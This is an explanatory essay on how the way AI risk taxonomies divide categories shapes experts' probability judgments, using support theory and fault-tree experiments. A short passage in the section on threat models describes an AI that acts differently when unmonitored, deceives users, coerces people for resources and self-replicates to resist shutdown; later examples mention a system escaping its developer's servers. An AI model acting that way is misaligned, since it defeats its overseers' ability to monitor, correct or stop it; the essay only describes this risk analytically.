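# How the level of detail in AI risk taxonomies affects expert judgments of likelihood

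## What AI risk taxonomies are and how experts put likelihoods on them

An AI risk taxonomy sorts the possible harms from artificial intelligence into categories and subcategories. Companies use taxonomies to decide what to test their systems for, and regulators use them to decide which harms need rules. Many of the harms have never happened, or never on the scale people fear, so researchers can't estimate their likelihood from past cases. Instead, they ask experts, often about one category at a time.

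AI risk taxonomies differ considerably in granularity, meaning how finely they divide their subject. In laboratory experiments, psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more probable when its parts are listed separately than when it is described as a whole, and that people often fail to notice what a list leaves out. If AI experts react to categories the same way, part of the likelihood they give a risk comes from how the taxonomy happens to divide the risks.

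### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database that gathers many of these lists. To compile it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024, *The AI Risk Repository*) searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers in April 2024 for English-language documents that proposed a classification of AI risks. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. They screened 7,945 of 17,288 records, using software that learns from a reviewer's early choices and puts the papers most likely to be relevant first. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43.

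The team copied every category and subcategory from each document as originally presented. Each "risk" in the database is therefore a category or subcategory from one of these documents. For example, "Privacy risks" is one entry, and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" is another.

The number of risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository depends partly on how finely its source frameworks divide them. The first version held 777 risks from 43 frameworks, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *MIT Researchers Create an AI Risk Repository* (2024). The repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) put the total at more than 1,000 risks from 56 frameworks by December 2024, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cited 1,725 risks from 74 by mid-2026. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), thirteen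 new frameworks added about 300 entries in December 2024, nine more added about 600 in April 2025, and another nine added about 200 in December 2025. The April frameworks added three times as many entries as the December 2025 ones because they divided risks more finely, so the difference is not evidence that AI was more dangerous in April.

To sort the entries, the team built the Domain Taxonomy. They started with a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which divided language-model risks into six areas. One researcher sorted 100 entries into these areas, revised the areas where entries did not fit, did the same with another 100, and then sorted the remaining 577. The taxonomy now has seven domains and 24 subdomains, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative lists in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* on the database's public page.

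| Domain | Number of subdomains | Subdomains (names shortened) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Compromise of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and targeted manipulation |
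| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 6 | Power centralization; inequality and job quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

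Misinformation has two subdomains and AI system safety has six. If an expert gave every subdomain the same likelihood, the total for AI system safety would be three times the total for misinformation, only because it has more subdomains.

The drafts that Slattery and colleagues published with their paper show that the taxonomy's subdomains could easily have been divided differently. One draft gave lethal autonomous weapons their own subcategory. The next draft removed it, and the final version mentions these weapons in the definition of "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", on the ground that such harm mostly follows from purposeful human decisions. Late in the process, the team also separated "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" from "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", because the original subdomain mixed how a system behaves with what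 it can do. Multi-agent risks, meaning harms that arise when AI systems interact with one another, became the 24th subdomain in 2025, with a description that draws heavily on one paper by Hammond and colleagues. These choices are all defensible, but they affected what experts saw when researchers later asked them to rate the subdomains. Dangerous capabilities and conflicting goals were now separate items, while autonomous weapons were grouped with cyberattacks and mass harm.

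The rows also vary widely in breadth. "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" covers a criminal writing malware more cheaply, a state fielding autonomous weapons and a group designing a pathogen. These acts differ in who could do them, how often they might happen and, perhaps by a factor of millions, how many people they could kill. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" ranges from a student handing in an AI-written essay to blackmail with fabricated sexual images. Other rows are much narrower. The discrimination domain has one row for systems that treat groups unfairly and another for systems that work less well for some groups than for others.

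### From a category to a likelihood

A threat model describes, step by step, how a particular harm could happen, which a category name does not. Under "AI pursuing its own goals", Slattery and colleagues assemble one from several of their source documents. In it, an AI system recognises when nobody is monitoring it, deceives its users about its aims, persuades or coerces people into giving it resources, and uses the resources to copy and improve itself so that it can resist a shutdown. Some frameworks consist largely of threat models. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists one by Chin (2025) that models pathways for six catastrophic risks, with sudden and gradual loss of control as separate cases.

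One subdomain can contain dozens of threat models, so two experts who rate the same row may have different ones in mind. Slattery and colleagues also state that the database does not show how likely or serious a risk is, or how one risk affects another.

Likelihoods come from elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability judgments from people. A common form is the Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran one in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated the 24 subdomains. They describe the resulting percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as frequencies checked against events. There are no true values to compare the percentages with yet, but they can still be checked for whether they are consistent with one another, as probability theory requires.

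### The additivity rule

If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B), when A and B exclude each other.

In an invented example, an expert puts the chance that an AI-related failure will black out a large city next year at 6%. The main cause of the first such blackout would be either a deliberate attack or a malfunction, so if the expert gives attacks 4%, malfunctions must get 2%. Attacks can be divided further into those by states (3%) and those by anyone else (1%), and the total is still 6%. More divisions would not change the total, because the categories would still cover the same possible blackouts.

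Suppose the same expert, shown the three smaller categories, gives each of them 3%. The parts then add up to 9%, more than the 6% given to the whole. Psychologists call this judgment subadditive, meaning that the parts of an event receive more probability in total than the event as a whole. If the expert gave each part 1%, the total would be 3% and the judgment would be superadditive. In both cases, even someone who knows nothing about power grids can tell that at least one of the numbers is wrong.

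The test works only on a partition, a division of all possibilities into categories that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The Domain Taxonomy is not a partition and its authors do not present it as one. They note that AI-generated disinformation could sit under misinformation or under malicious use, and Saeri and colleagues make the same point about an AI system that helps somebody synthesize a bioweapon, which plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons". For events that overlap, the rule needs a correction:

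P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that an expert gives a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities 10% and a catastrophe from weapons 8%, and that 5 percentage points of each come from the same AI-designed bioweapon. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 13%. Adding the rows would give 18% because it would count the bioweapon twice. Slattery and colleagues filed each database entry under the single most relevant heading, but an expert judging the likelihood of "dangerous capabilities" has no reason to leave out the bioweapon just because the database would list it under another heading.

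Some rows are also causes, while others are harms. If a company rushing to beat its rivals releases an unreliable system and people die, the deaths count under both "competitive dynamics" and "lack of capability or robustness", and perhaps under "governance failure" too.

Distinct harms can occur within the same five years, so their probabilities can correctly add up to more than 100%. If 24 separate catastrophes each have a 10% chance, the probabilities sum to 240%. The chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 10%, if they always occurred together, and would be about 92% if they were independent. A large sum across the rows of an expert survey is therefore not evidence that the experts judged subadditively. To test for that, a researcher has to ask about the same event both as a whole and in parts that don't overlap and together cover the event.

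### More categories, or more steps

Granularity can increase in two ways, and they pull a careless judge in opposite directions.

One way to add detail to a taxonomy is to split a category into several at the same level. The weapons subdomain, for example, could become three categories covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous weapons. The likelihood that at least one of these risks occurs is the sum of their likelihoods, corrected for overlap.

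The other way is to put more steps into one causal chain. A threat model for a biological attack might have a group obtain a capable AI system, get usable help from it, and then carry out the attack. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. With invented values of 50%, 40% and 30%, that is 6%. Someone who splits the first step in two should choose values whose product is still 50%, such as 80% and 62.5%, so that the chain's probability stays at 6%.

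Suppose an expert gives the same probability whatever the question. At 5% per category, three mutually exclusive categories total 15%, and six total 30%. At 70% per step, a three-step chain has a probability of about 34%, and a six-step chain about 12%. Adding categories raises the estimated risk and adding steps lowers it, even though the expert's knowledge hasn't changed. Real experts are less mechanical, but the example shows that not every kind of detail makes a risk seem likelier. A chain also covers only one route to the harm, so its probability is a lower bound for the category it belongs to. The gap between that bound and the true figure depends on the routes left out.

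### Three claims to test

Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing the name of an event with a list of the ways it could happen. If the laboratory findings on unpacking carry over to AI risk, dividing a category should raise its judged likelihood. Experts who rate cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous weapons separately should give weapons a higher total likelihood than experts who rate them as a single category, even after allowing for overlap. However, specialists may already think of every item on the list when they hear "weapons", in which case writing it out would add nothing. Experiments with professionals are needed to test whether expertise removes the effect.

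Another claim is that experts who work through a list of risks don't notice the pathways missing from it, and so give them too little probability. Many lists guard against this with a catch-all category such as "all other causes". The Repository's other taxonomy, which sorts risks by who or what caused them, whether on purpose, and when, has an "Other" option under each heading, but the Domain Taxonomy has none. Slattery, who leads the project, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people who consult one or two frameworks may believe they have the full picture while "navigating AI with significant blind spots". The average framework at the time mentioned only about a third of the subdomains, which gives the worry some support but doesn't establish what readers fail to notice.

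The last claim is about attention (money, rules, tests and working hours), not probability. On this view, cataloguing familiar harms in detail draws attention away from catastrophic ones, which sit in a few coarse categories. For example, a discrimination risk with a precise name and a known test gets an owner and a budget, while "loss of control" gets a paragraph. Researchers can now check part of this claim because *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) matched over 1,000 governance documents to the categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) agrees that the choice of what to name and measure shapes which harms get priority. But it argues that imagined catastrophes dominated public discussion in September 2026, after warnings from the heads of leading AI companies, at the expense of harms people already suffer. Both accounts could be right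 if catalogues influence the people who write tests and rules while warnings from company heads influence the news.

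## Theories of why dividing a category changes its judged probability

Psychologists have two main explanations for why dividing a category changes its judged probability. In support theory, the change comes from what people think of when they read a description, while in research on partition dependence, it comes from the number of categories over which they spread their probability. The difference matters for AI experts because they may learn nothing new from a longer list but still have more categories to assign probabilities to.

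### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If either A or B must be true, but not both, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

In an invented example, a researcher asks an expert whether the first AI catastrophe will come from loss of control or from something else. The expert gives loss of control a support of 2 and everything else a support of 8, so the answer is 2/10, or 20%. The researcher then replaces "loss of control" with three routes to it, such as a system escaping from its developer's servers. If each route has a support of 1.2, their total is 3.6, and the answer rises to 3.6/11.6, or 31%.

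Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, suggest that listing possibilities can make them more salient or remind people of ones they would have overlooked. They also argue that people seem to form one overall impression of a broad category instead of adding up its parts, and that this impression leaves out much of the evidence for particular parts. An expert who already knows all three routes doesn't need the reminder, but could still give them more weight after seeing them written out.

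In the 1994 version of the theory, a list had exactly as much support as its parts had separately. Rottenstreich and Tversky loosened this in 1997. For an event A made up of two parts that don't overlap, the revised rule is

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

If the expert partly merges the three routes back into one idea, the routes' combined support might be 3 instead of 3.6, which gives a judged probability of 27%. Listing the routes inside a single question should therefore raise the judged probability less than asking about each route separately.

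Describing the alternatives in more detail has the opposite effect. Suppose the researcher leaves "loss of control" as it is but lists the kinds of misuse and malfunction that make up "something else". If this raises the support for "something else" from 8 to 12, the judged probability of loss of control falls from 20% to 14%. In this theory, a coarse category's judged probability falls when the other categories become more detailed, even if nobody learns anything new about the coarse category.

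Koehler and colleagues also explain why new evidence can raise every answer at once. When people judge one suspect in a crime story, they compare that suspect with a vague "someone else", and they discount the evidence against the others. In their model the discount grows with the support for the suspect in question:

d = 1 − b × s(A).

Here d is the fraction of the other suspects' support that still counts. Koehler and colleagues estimated b at 1.2 for crime stories, with support on a scale from 0 to 1. If one of four equally suspicious suspects is guilty, each should get 25%. With a support of 0.25 for each suspect, the model predicts that each will get 32%, which adds up to 129%. If new clues raise every suspect's support to 0.5, the prediction rises to 45% each, or 182% in total. Participants' actual totals for the murder story rose from 143% to 181% when they read more incriminating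 details.

After the release of a much more capable AI model, experts who judge possible causes of the first AI catastrophe one by one might raise the probability of every cause, although the probabilities should still sum to 100%. Raising every probability could be correct for risks that can all occur, such as job losses and cyberattacks.

### The pull towards equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about five possible causes might give each of them one fifth. This equal share, one divided by the number of categories, is the ignorance prior. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from it and then adjust too little for what they know. Their judgments therefore depend on the number of categories, an effect called partition dependence. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of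 Continuous Variables*, use a weighted combination of support and an equal-shares prior, which in a simple form is

judgment = (1 − w) × belief + w/n,

where n is the number of categories and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull.

Suppose w is 0.3 and an expert believes, however the categories are divided, that there is a 10% chance that loss of control will cause the first AI catastrophe. (These numbers are invented too.) With five categories, the expert reports 7% + 6% = 13%. If the survey's designer splits each of the other four categories into five, there are 21 rows, and the figure for loss of control drops to 7% + 1.4% = 8.4%. If the designer splits only loss of control into five, there are nine rows, and its five parts total 7% + 16.7% = 23.7%.

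The pull raises a category's judged probability when the category's share of the rows is larger than the probability the expert believes it has. Suppose an expert has to divide 100% among the 24 rows of the Domain Taxonomy, and believes that AI system safety (six rows) and misinformation (two rows) each have a 15% chance of causing the next serious incident. With the same w, the expert would give the AI system safety rows a total of 18% and the misinformation rows a total of 13%.

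Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, derives a different formula from an assumption about what people want. They want to report something close to their real belief, but they also want to stay noncommittal, which means spreading probability evenly. The best compromise is

judgment of one category = belief^λ / (sum of belief^λ over all categories).

If λ is 1, people report what they believe, and if it is 0, they report equal shares. Values between 0 and 1 make judgments subadditive, and values above 1 make them superadditive. For λ up to 1, this model is a special case of support theory in which the support for a category is the belief in it raised to the power λ. The two theories can therefore describe the same answers but explain them differently.

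The table applies both formulas to the invented expert, whose belief in the other causes is spread evenly among them.

| How the survey divides the causes | Rows | Weighted average, w = 0.3 | Power formula, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control and four other causes | 5 | 13% | 12.4% |
| Each of the other four split in five | 21 | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| Only loss of control split in five (total) | 9 | 23.7% | 18.7% |

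The formulas disagree more about very unlikely events. If an expert believes loss of control has a 0.1% chance among five causes, the weighted average predicts an answer of 6.1%, about 60 times the belief, because that formula can't give an answer below w/n. The power formula predicts about 0.5%, or 5 times the belief. Inferring an expert's belief from their answer therefore requires knowing which formula is more accurate for small probabilities.

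The strength of the pull may also vary with the partition. Suleymanov fitted the model to judgments about coin flips and found that a single value of λ improved the fit overall but made it worse for some partitions. The suggested reason is that people are more confident about some events than others. An AI expert might be confident about the probability of misuse as a whole but unsure how to divide it between cyberattacks and biological weapons. A value of w or λ measured with one taxonomy may therefore not apply to another.

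An uninformative split would help distinguish the effect of reminding people of dangers from the pull towards equal shares. Suppose a survey divides loss of control into cases that start on a weekday and cases that start at a weekend. This reminds nobody of a new danger, but it adds a row, so the equal-shares formula gives a higher total for loss of control. Fox and Clemen conclude that neither the greater availability of listed events, nor ambiguous category names, nor participants' guesses about what the researcher wants can fully account for partition dependence. They also found that the pull was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but it persisted even among top experts in decision analysis.

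### Answers that must sum to 100% and answers that need not

If experts' answers have to sum to 100%, any probability they give to a new category must come from the others. If they instead rate each risk separately, they can raise one estimate without lowering another, so splitting cyberattacks into five categories need not change their estimate for loss of control.

When people rate categories separately, their judgments are still pulled towards equal shares, but the shares are different. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, which presents a mathematical model of probability judgment, describes an experiment with two versions of a question about next week's weather. People asked for the probability that Sunday will be hotter than any other day lean towards one half, because they think of two outcomes. They lean towards one seventh when asked for the probability that the hottest day will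 be Sunday. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several experiments of this type with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the earlier findings, though the effects were weaker.

An expert who rates a single risk may likewise think of two outcomes, that it happens or that it doesn't. With n = 2, the invented expert from before reports 7% + 15% = 22% for loss of control, however many other risks are on the form. If the survey splits loss of control into five parts and the expert believes each has a 2% chance, each gets 1.4% + 15% = 16.4%. The parts then total 82%, compared with 23.7% when all answers had to sum to 100%. These sizes are only illustrative, since w could well differ between the two formats. But with separate ratings, a category's estimate doesn't depend on how finely the other categories are divided, while splitting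 the category itself produces a much larger total.

Some questions mix the two formats. A survey might take one risk at a time and ask experts to divide 100% among five levels of severity, so only the levels compete with one another. With w at 0.3, an expert who believes the top level has a 2% chance would report 7.4%, and adding a sixth level would lower that to 6.4%.

Random error could produce a similar pattern without any starting share. In the model that Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, propose, people judge probabilities by counting remembered instances, and they sometimes misread one. If they misread each instance with probability e, their average judgment is

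(1 − 2e) × true proportion + e.

For two outcomes, the random-error model gives the same formula as the equal-shares model, with w = 2e. The judged probabilities of two opposite events still sum to 100% on average, but when a category is divided into more parts, the sum of their judged probabilities exceeds that of the whole by a larger amount. Separate ratings alone therefore can't show whether experts start from one half or make random mistakes. The memory model is harder to apply to AI catastrophes because experts would have to count imagined cases.

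### The conjunction fallacy

Adding a cause or another condition to an event makes it narrower, and a narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that contains it:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

People who judge the narrower event more probable commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested this on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group judged the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other judged the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The average was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.)

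Tversky and Kahneman propose that people partly judge how naturally one event leads to the other. In another test, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to another, unrelated man, the share making the error fell to 29%. Mentioning a plausible cause also seems to raise judged probability less if people would have thought of it anyway. The forecasters judged a 30% drop in American oil consumption only somewhat less likely than the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.22% against 0.36%). Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the drop alone made the forecasters think of prices.

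Random error may explain some of these mistakes, because a person who estimates two similar probabilities will sometimes put them in the wrong order. But if the error rate is the same for both questions, the broader event should still get the higher average. The forecasters gave the narrower event the higher average, so random error could explain their result only if it were greater for the longer description.

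Adding steps to an AI threat model lowers its judged probability when experts estimate each step and multiply the results. But if experts read the whole story and give a single number, a step that explains the next one may raise that number. For example, "an AI company loses control of a model after thieves copy it" may sound more likely than "an AI company loses control of a model", although the second description covers every case of the first.

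### Why a catch-all category is hard to judge

A catch-all category ensures that a list covers every possibility, but experts have little information with which to judge its probability. In support theory, it is an extreme case of a vague description. According to Koehler and colleagues, people picture such a category through the features its members share and overlook those that only one member has. If only one of several suspects covered by "someone else" is left-handed, people don't picture "someone else" as left-handed, so evidence that the burglar was left-handed doesn't make that category seem more likely to them.

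A catch-all category covers the many unlikely ways AI could cause a catastrophe that a taxonomy doesn't list. These may have almost nothing in common, so evidence for any one of them is easy to miss. Tversky and Kahneman add that people who rely on scenarios tend to rate the probability of an outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways below that of an equally probable one that follows from a series of likely steps.

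The catch-all also counts as one row in the pull towards equal shares, however much it contains. Suppose an expert believes that unlisted causes have a 20% chance. With w at 0.3, the expert reports 20% if there are five rows (four named causes and the catch-all), but 15.4% if the designer splits the four named causes into 20, even though the 20 cover nothing new.

Some of the causes that belong in a catch-all category are unknown to everyone. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Scientists have often chosen the best theory they could think of, only for later generations to accept one that none of them had imagined. Experts can't list causes nobody has thought of, and it's unclear how evidence should change the probability of the catch-all, because they would need to say how likely that evidence would be if an unknown cause were at work. In fields with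 many past accidents, experts can look up how often the cause was missing from earlier lists, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, give a formal model of decisions in which a person's beliefs depend on which events a description lists explicitly. They suggest that the model can represent contingencies the person had not foreseen. On that reading, an expert may consider a danger for the first time when a taxonomy names it instead of leaving it in a catch-all category.

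### When a changed answer is a bias

If an expert assigns loss of control a probability of 20% as a single category, but a total of 31% when it is split into three routes that together cover the same event, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which answer is wrong.

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that it can be reasonable to give a different answer when the description changes. They write mainly about choices and evaluations, such as how people rate a treatment with an "85% survival rate" or a "15% mortality rate". Two logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information because people learn something from the speaker's choice of description. A list of routes to loss of control likewise suggests that somebody found them plausible. If the expert had overlooked one, 31% may be a better-informed answer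 than 20%. But a designer could also list ten far-fetched routes, which would mislead an expert who took the list as evidence.

In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, people judge probabilities from a small number of mental samples, and they start from equal shares because they have no reason to favour any outcome. With few samples, it is sensible to stay close to that starting point, and its influence weakens as people learn more. But equal shares depend on how somebody has drawn up the categories. An expert who knows nothing about loss of control has no reason to give it a fifth on a form with five categories and a twenty-first on a form with 21. The number of categories would be useful evidence if the designer had tried to make them equally likely. The Domain Taxonomy was designed to sort documents, so its category counts are weak evidence of likelihood.

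Tversky and Kahneman call a judgment a fallacy only if most people who make it would accept, after an explanation, that they made a real conceptual error and should have known the right answer or how to find it. An expert who raised the figure for loss of control because it was split into weekday and weekend rows would probably accept that. An expert who says "I had forgotten about that route" is admitting to a gap in knowledge rather than a fallacy.

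Researchers can test whether a detailed list changes experts' estimates by reminding them of risks or by changing the answer format. They give two groups the same list, then ask one group for a single overall probability and the other for a probability for each item. Both groups have the same reminders, so if the totals still differ, the cause is the answer format.

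## Fault-tree experiments on omitted and divided branches

A fault tree is a diagram that divides the ways a system can fail into branches. Engineers draw them for systems such as nuclear reactors, which have too short a record of accidents to estimate the risks from past cases. They have to decide which branches to include and how to divide them, just as the designer of an AI risk taxonomy does. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how these decisions affect people's estimates, using a tree of the reasons why a car won't start. People hardly noticed missing branches. More detail within the branches made little difference, but people judged a branch more important when the researchers drew it as two.

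### Removing branches

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips that started at least a minute late because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused, with the estimates summing to 100. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) report that 93 college students saw the full tree, another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. All participants read a warning that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

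Students who saw the full tree blamed the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 39% of delays, and all other problems for 8%. Students who didn't see those three branches should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put 14%. For the other shortened tree, the figure should have been 61%, but it was 23%.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The second group put 22% under "all other problems" when they should have put 44% there.

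| Average share of delays | Students, full tree | Students, no starting, ignition or mischief | Students, no battery, fuel or engine | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% | – | 41% | 48% |
| Starting system | 20% | – | 36% | 11% | – |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% | – | 10% | 23% |
| Ignition system | 14% | – | 34% | 25% | – |
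| Engine | 8% | 12% | – | 5% | 7% |
| Mischief | 5% | – | 7% | 3% | – |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% | 23% | 6% | 22% |
| "All other problems" if people had allowed fully for the missing branches | – | 47% | 61% | – | 44% |
| "All other problems" if people had ignored the missing branches | – | 13% | 17% | – | 10% |

The last row shows what the answers would be if people completely forgot the missing causes and divided the 100 delays among the remaining branches in the same proportions as before. For the tree without starting, ignition and mischief, this predicts 43% for the battery, 32% for the fuel system, 12% for the engine and 13% for everything else. The students' averages were within about one percentage point of all four predictions, so they answered almost exactly as if the missing causes did not exist.

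The mechanics' 22% is about a third of the way from ignoring the missing branches (10%) to allowing for them fully (44%), while the students with the same tree had barely moved. That is a bigger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. But groups of 13 and 16 are too small to show how much expertise helped, and part of the difference could be chance. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later paper on shortened fault trees, supports the idea that expertise helps somewhat. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still didn't adjust enough. AI specialists may also notice some of what a taxonomy leaves out and still give it too little probability.

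*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) reports that the students also rated the tree about equally complete whether they saw all of it or a version with half the causes deleted. Asking experts whether a list of AI risks looks complete may therefore be a poor way to find out whether it is.

In a second study of the car, people who saw a shortened tree repeated the first group's mistake and also judged it less likely that a car would fail to start for any reason. If AI experts react the same way, a taxonomy that leaves out several routes to catastrophe could make catastrophe as a whole seem less likely.

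### Adding detail and dividing branches

The researchers also varied how much detail they gave about each branch. Participants gave a branch about the same share whether they saw only its name or a full list of its faults.

Dividing a branch had a larger effect. The full tree listed four faults under the ignition system. In another version, the researchers kept two of them there and moved the other two to a new branch called the distribution system. They also combined the starting and ignition systems into one branch. Slovic and colleagues report that people attributed about 30% more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one. For example, a hypothetical branch that would get 20% of the blame on its own would get about 26% if it were split in two.

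Splitting the ignition system added no new faults to the tree, so the increase can't have come from reminding people of faults they had overlooked. Support theory and the tendency to give branches equal shares can both explain the increase.

These results limit the common claim that detail makes a risk seem more likely. In an AI risk taxonomy, adding examples to the definition of "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" is like adding detail within a branch, and might change experts' estimates very little. Giving blackmail its own row should have a larger effect, because it is like dividing a branch. Two taxonomies with the same examples could therefore produce different estimates if one puts the examples in definitions and the other puts them in separate rows.

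The car experiments can't show how much detail matters when people don't already know what a category contains. Most drivers know roughly what can go wrong with a car's fuel system, so naming it may be enough to bring the faults to mind. But "multi-agent risks" might mean little to an expert on privacy law, who could learn a lot from a few examples.

Slovic and colleagues give an example of how a list might alarm people. An engineer who wants to show that burying nuclear waste in a salt deposit is safe goes through the ways radioactive material could escape and explains why each is improbable. The audience may come away thinking that they hadn't realised so many things could go wrong. Slovic and colleagues did not test this example, but it is compatible with their finding about detail, because the engineer is telling people about new routes to an accident rather than elaborating on ones they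 already had in mind.

### Why people don't notice omissions

Fischhoff and colleagues' explanation is that the missing causes don't come to mind. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, wrongly judged that murder killed more people than diabetes. Newspapers reported murders far more often than deaths from diabetes. A category for "all other problems" gives people no examples, so they have to supply their own. If AI experts do the same, they may remember omitted risks that have been in the news and forget less dramatic ones.

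Another possibility is that people assume whoever drew the tree included the important causes, which would make a small share for "all other problems" a sensible answer. The instructions gave them some reason to think so by calling the named branches "major deficiencies". They also warned that the list was probably incomplete, but people could accept this and still believe that only minor causes were missing.

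Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people redefine the categories when branches are removed. For example, someone who sees both the battery and starting system branches might count a corroded cable between the battery and the starter under the starting system, while someone who sees only the battery branch might count it under the battery. The battery's share would then rise even though nobody had forgotten anything, and the supposedly correct share for "all other problems" would be too high.

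The 1978 results give some evidence against redefinition as the main explanation. If students had moved ignition faults to the nearest remaining branch, the battery's share should have risen much more than the fuel system's, but both rose by roughly 60%. Among the mechanics, the fuel system's share more than doubled while the battery's rose by less than a fifth, which also doesn't fit. Nor would redefinition explain why people who saw a shortened tree thought the car was less likely to fail at all. Either forgetting or trust would explain that, so researchers needed a different design to separate the two.

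Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, tested all three explanations. To test trust, they varied how credible the story behind the tree was. If trust were the cause, people with less reason to believe in the tree should have put more under "all other problems". To measure what comes to mind, they asked people to come up with causes of the fault themselves. To measure ambiguity, they looked at how people sorted causes into categories.

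Their results most strongly support forgetting as the explanation for the underestimation. Ambiguity made the problem worse when a tree's designer couldn't remove it from the causes or the categories. Participants had clear ideas about what makes a fault tree credible, but credibility explained none of the underestimation. For AI, this suggests that reminding experts of specific risks a taxonomy leaves out would help more than warning them not to trust it. Ambiguity may matter more for AI than it did for cars, though, because so many AI risks fit under several headings.

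*Getting an Anchor on Availability in Causal Judgment* (van Schie and van der Pligt, 1994) brought in anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting number. People who were told that 50,000 Americans die in motor vehicle accidents each year gave higher estimates for most other causes of death than people who were told that 1,000 die from electrocution, in some cases five times higher. A fault tree contains no such numbers, but people could start from an equal share for each branch.

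That starting point alone can't explain the students' answers. The weighted-average formula gives every category at least w/n, and students gave mischief only 5% on a tree with seven branches, so the pull w was at most about 0.36. With w at 0.36, "all other problems" should have received about 35% on the tree without starting, ignition and mischief, but it received 14%.

### From cars to risks without a record

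The researchers worked out the 47% for "all other problems" from the answers of students who saw the full tree, so they were testing whether two groups agreed with each other, not whether either was right. They did not rely on counts of how often each part stops a car from starting, though a garage could collect them. The same comparison is possible for AI risks, even if nobody knows how likely any of them really is. One group of experts could see a full taxonomy and another a version with half the rows removed and a catch-all category added.

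This method only detects omissions the researchers already know about. The full tree may also have left out important causes, in which case its 8% for "all other problems" was too low as well. A mechanic could check this for cars by recording every breakdown for a year and counting those that fit none of the six named branches, but there is no set of AI catastrophes to check in this way.

The missing branches were also familiar faults that had each stopped many cars, and the mechanics had probably repaired most of them. Causes of AI catastrophe that nobody has imagined should be harder to allow for. But specialists who know their field is new may be more suspicious of a list of AI risks than a driver is of a list of car faults. The experiments don't show which of these differences matters more.

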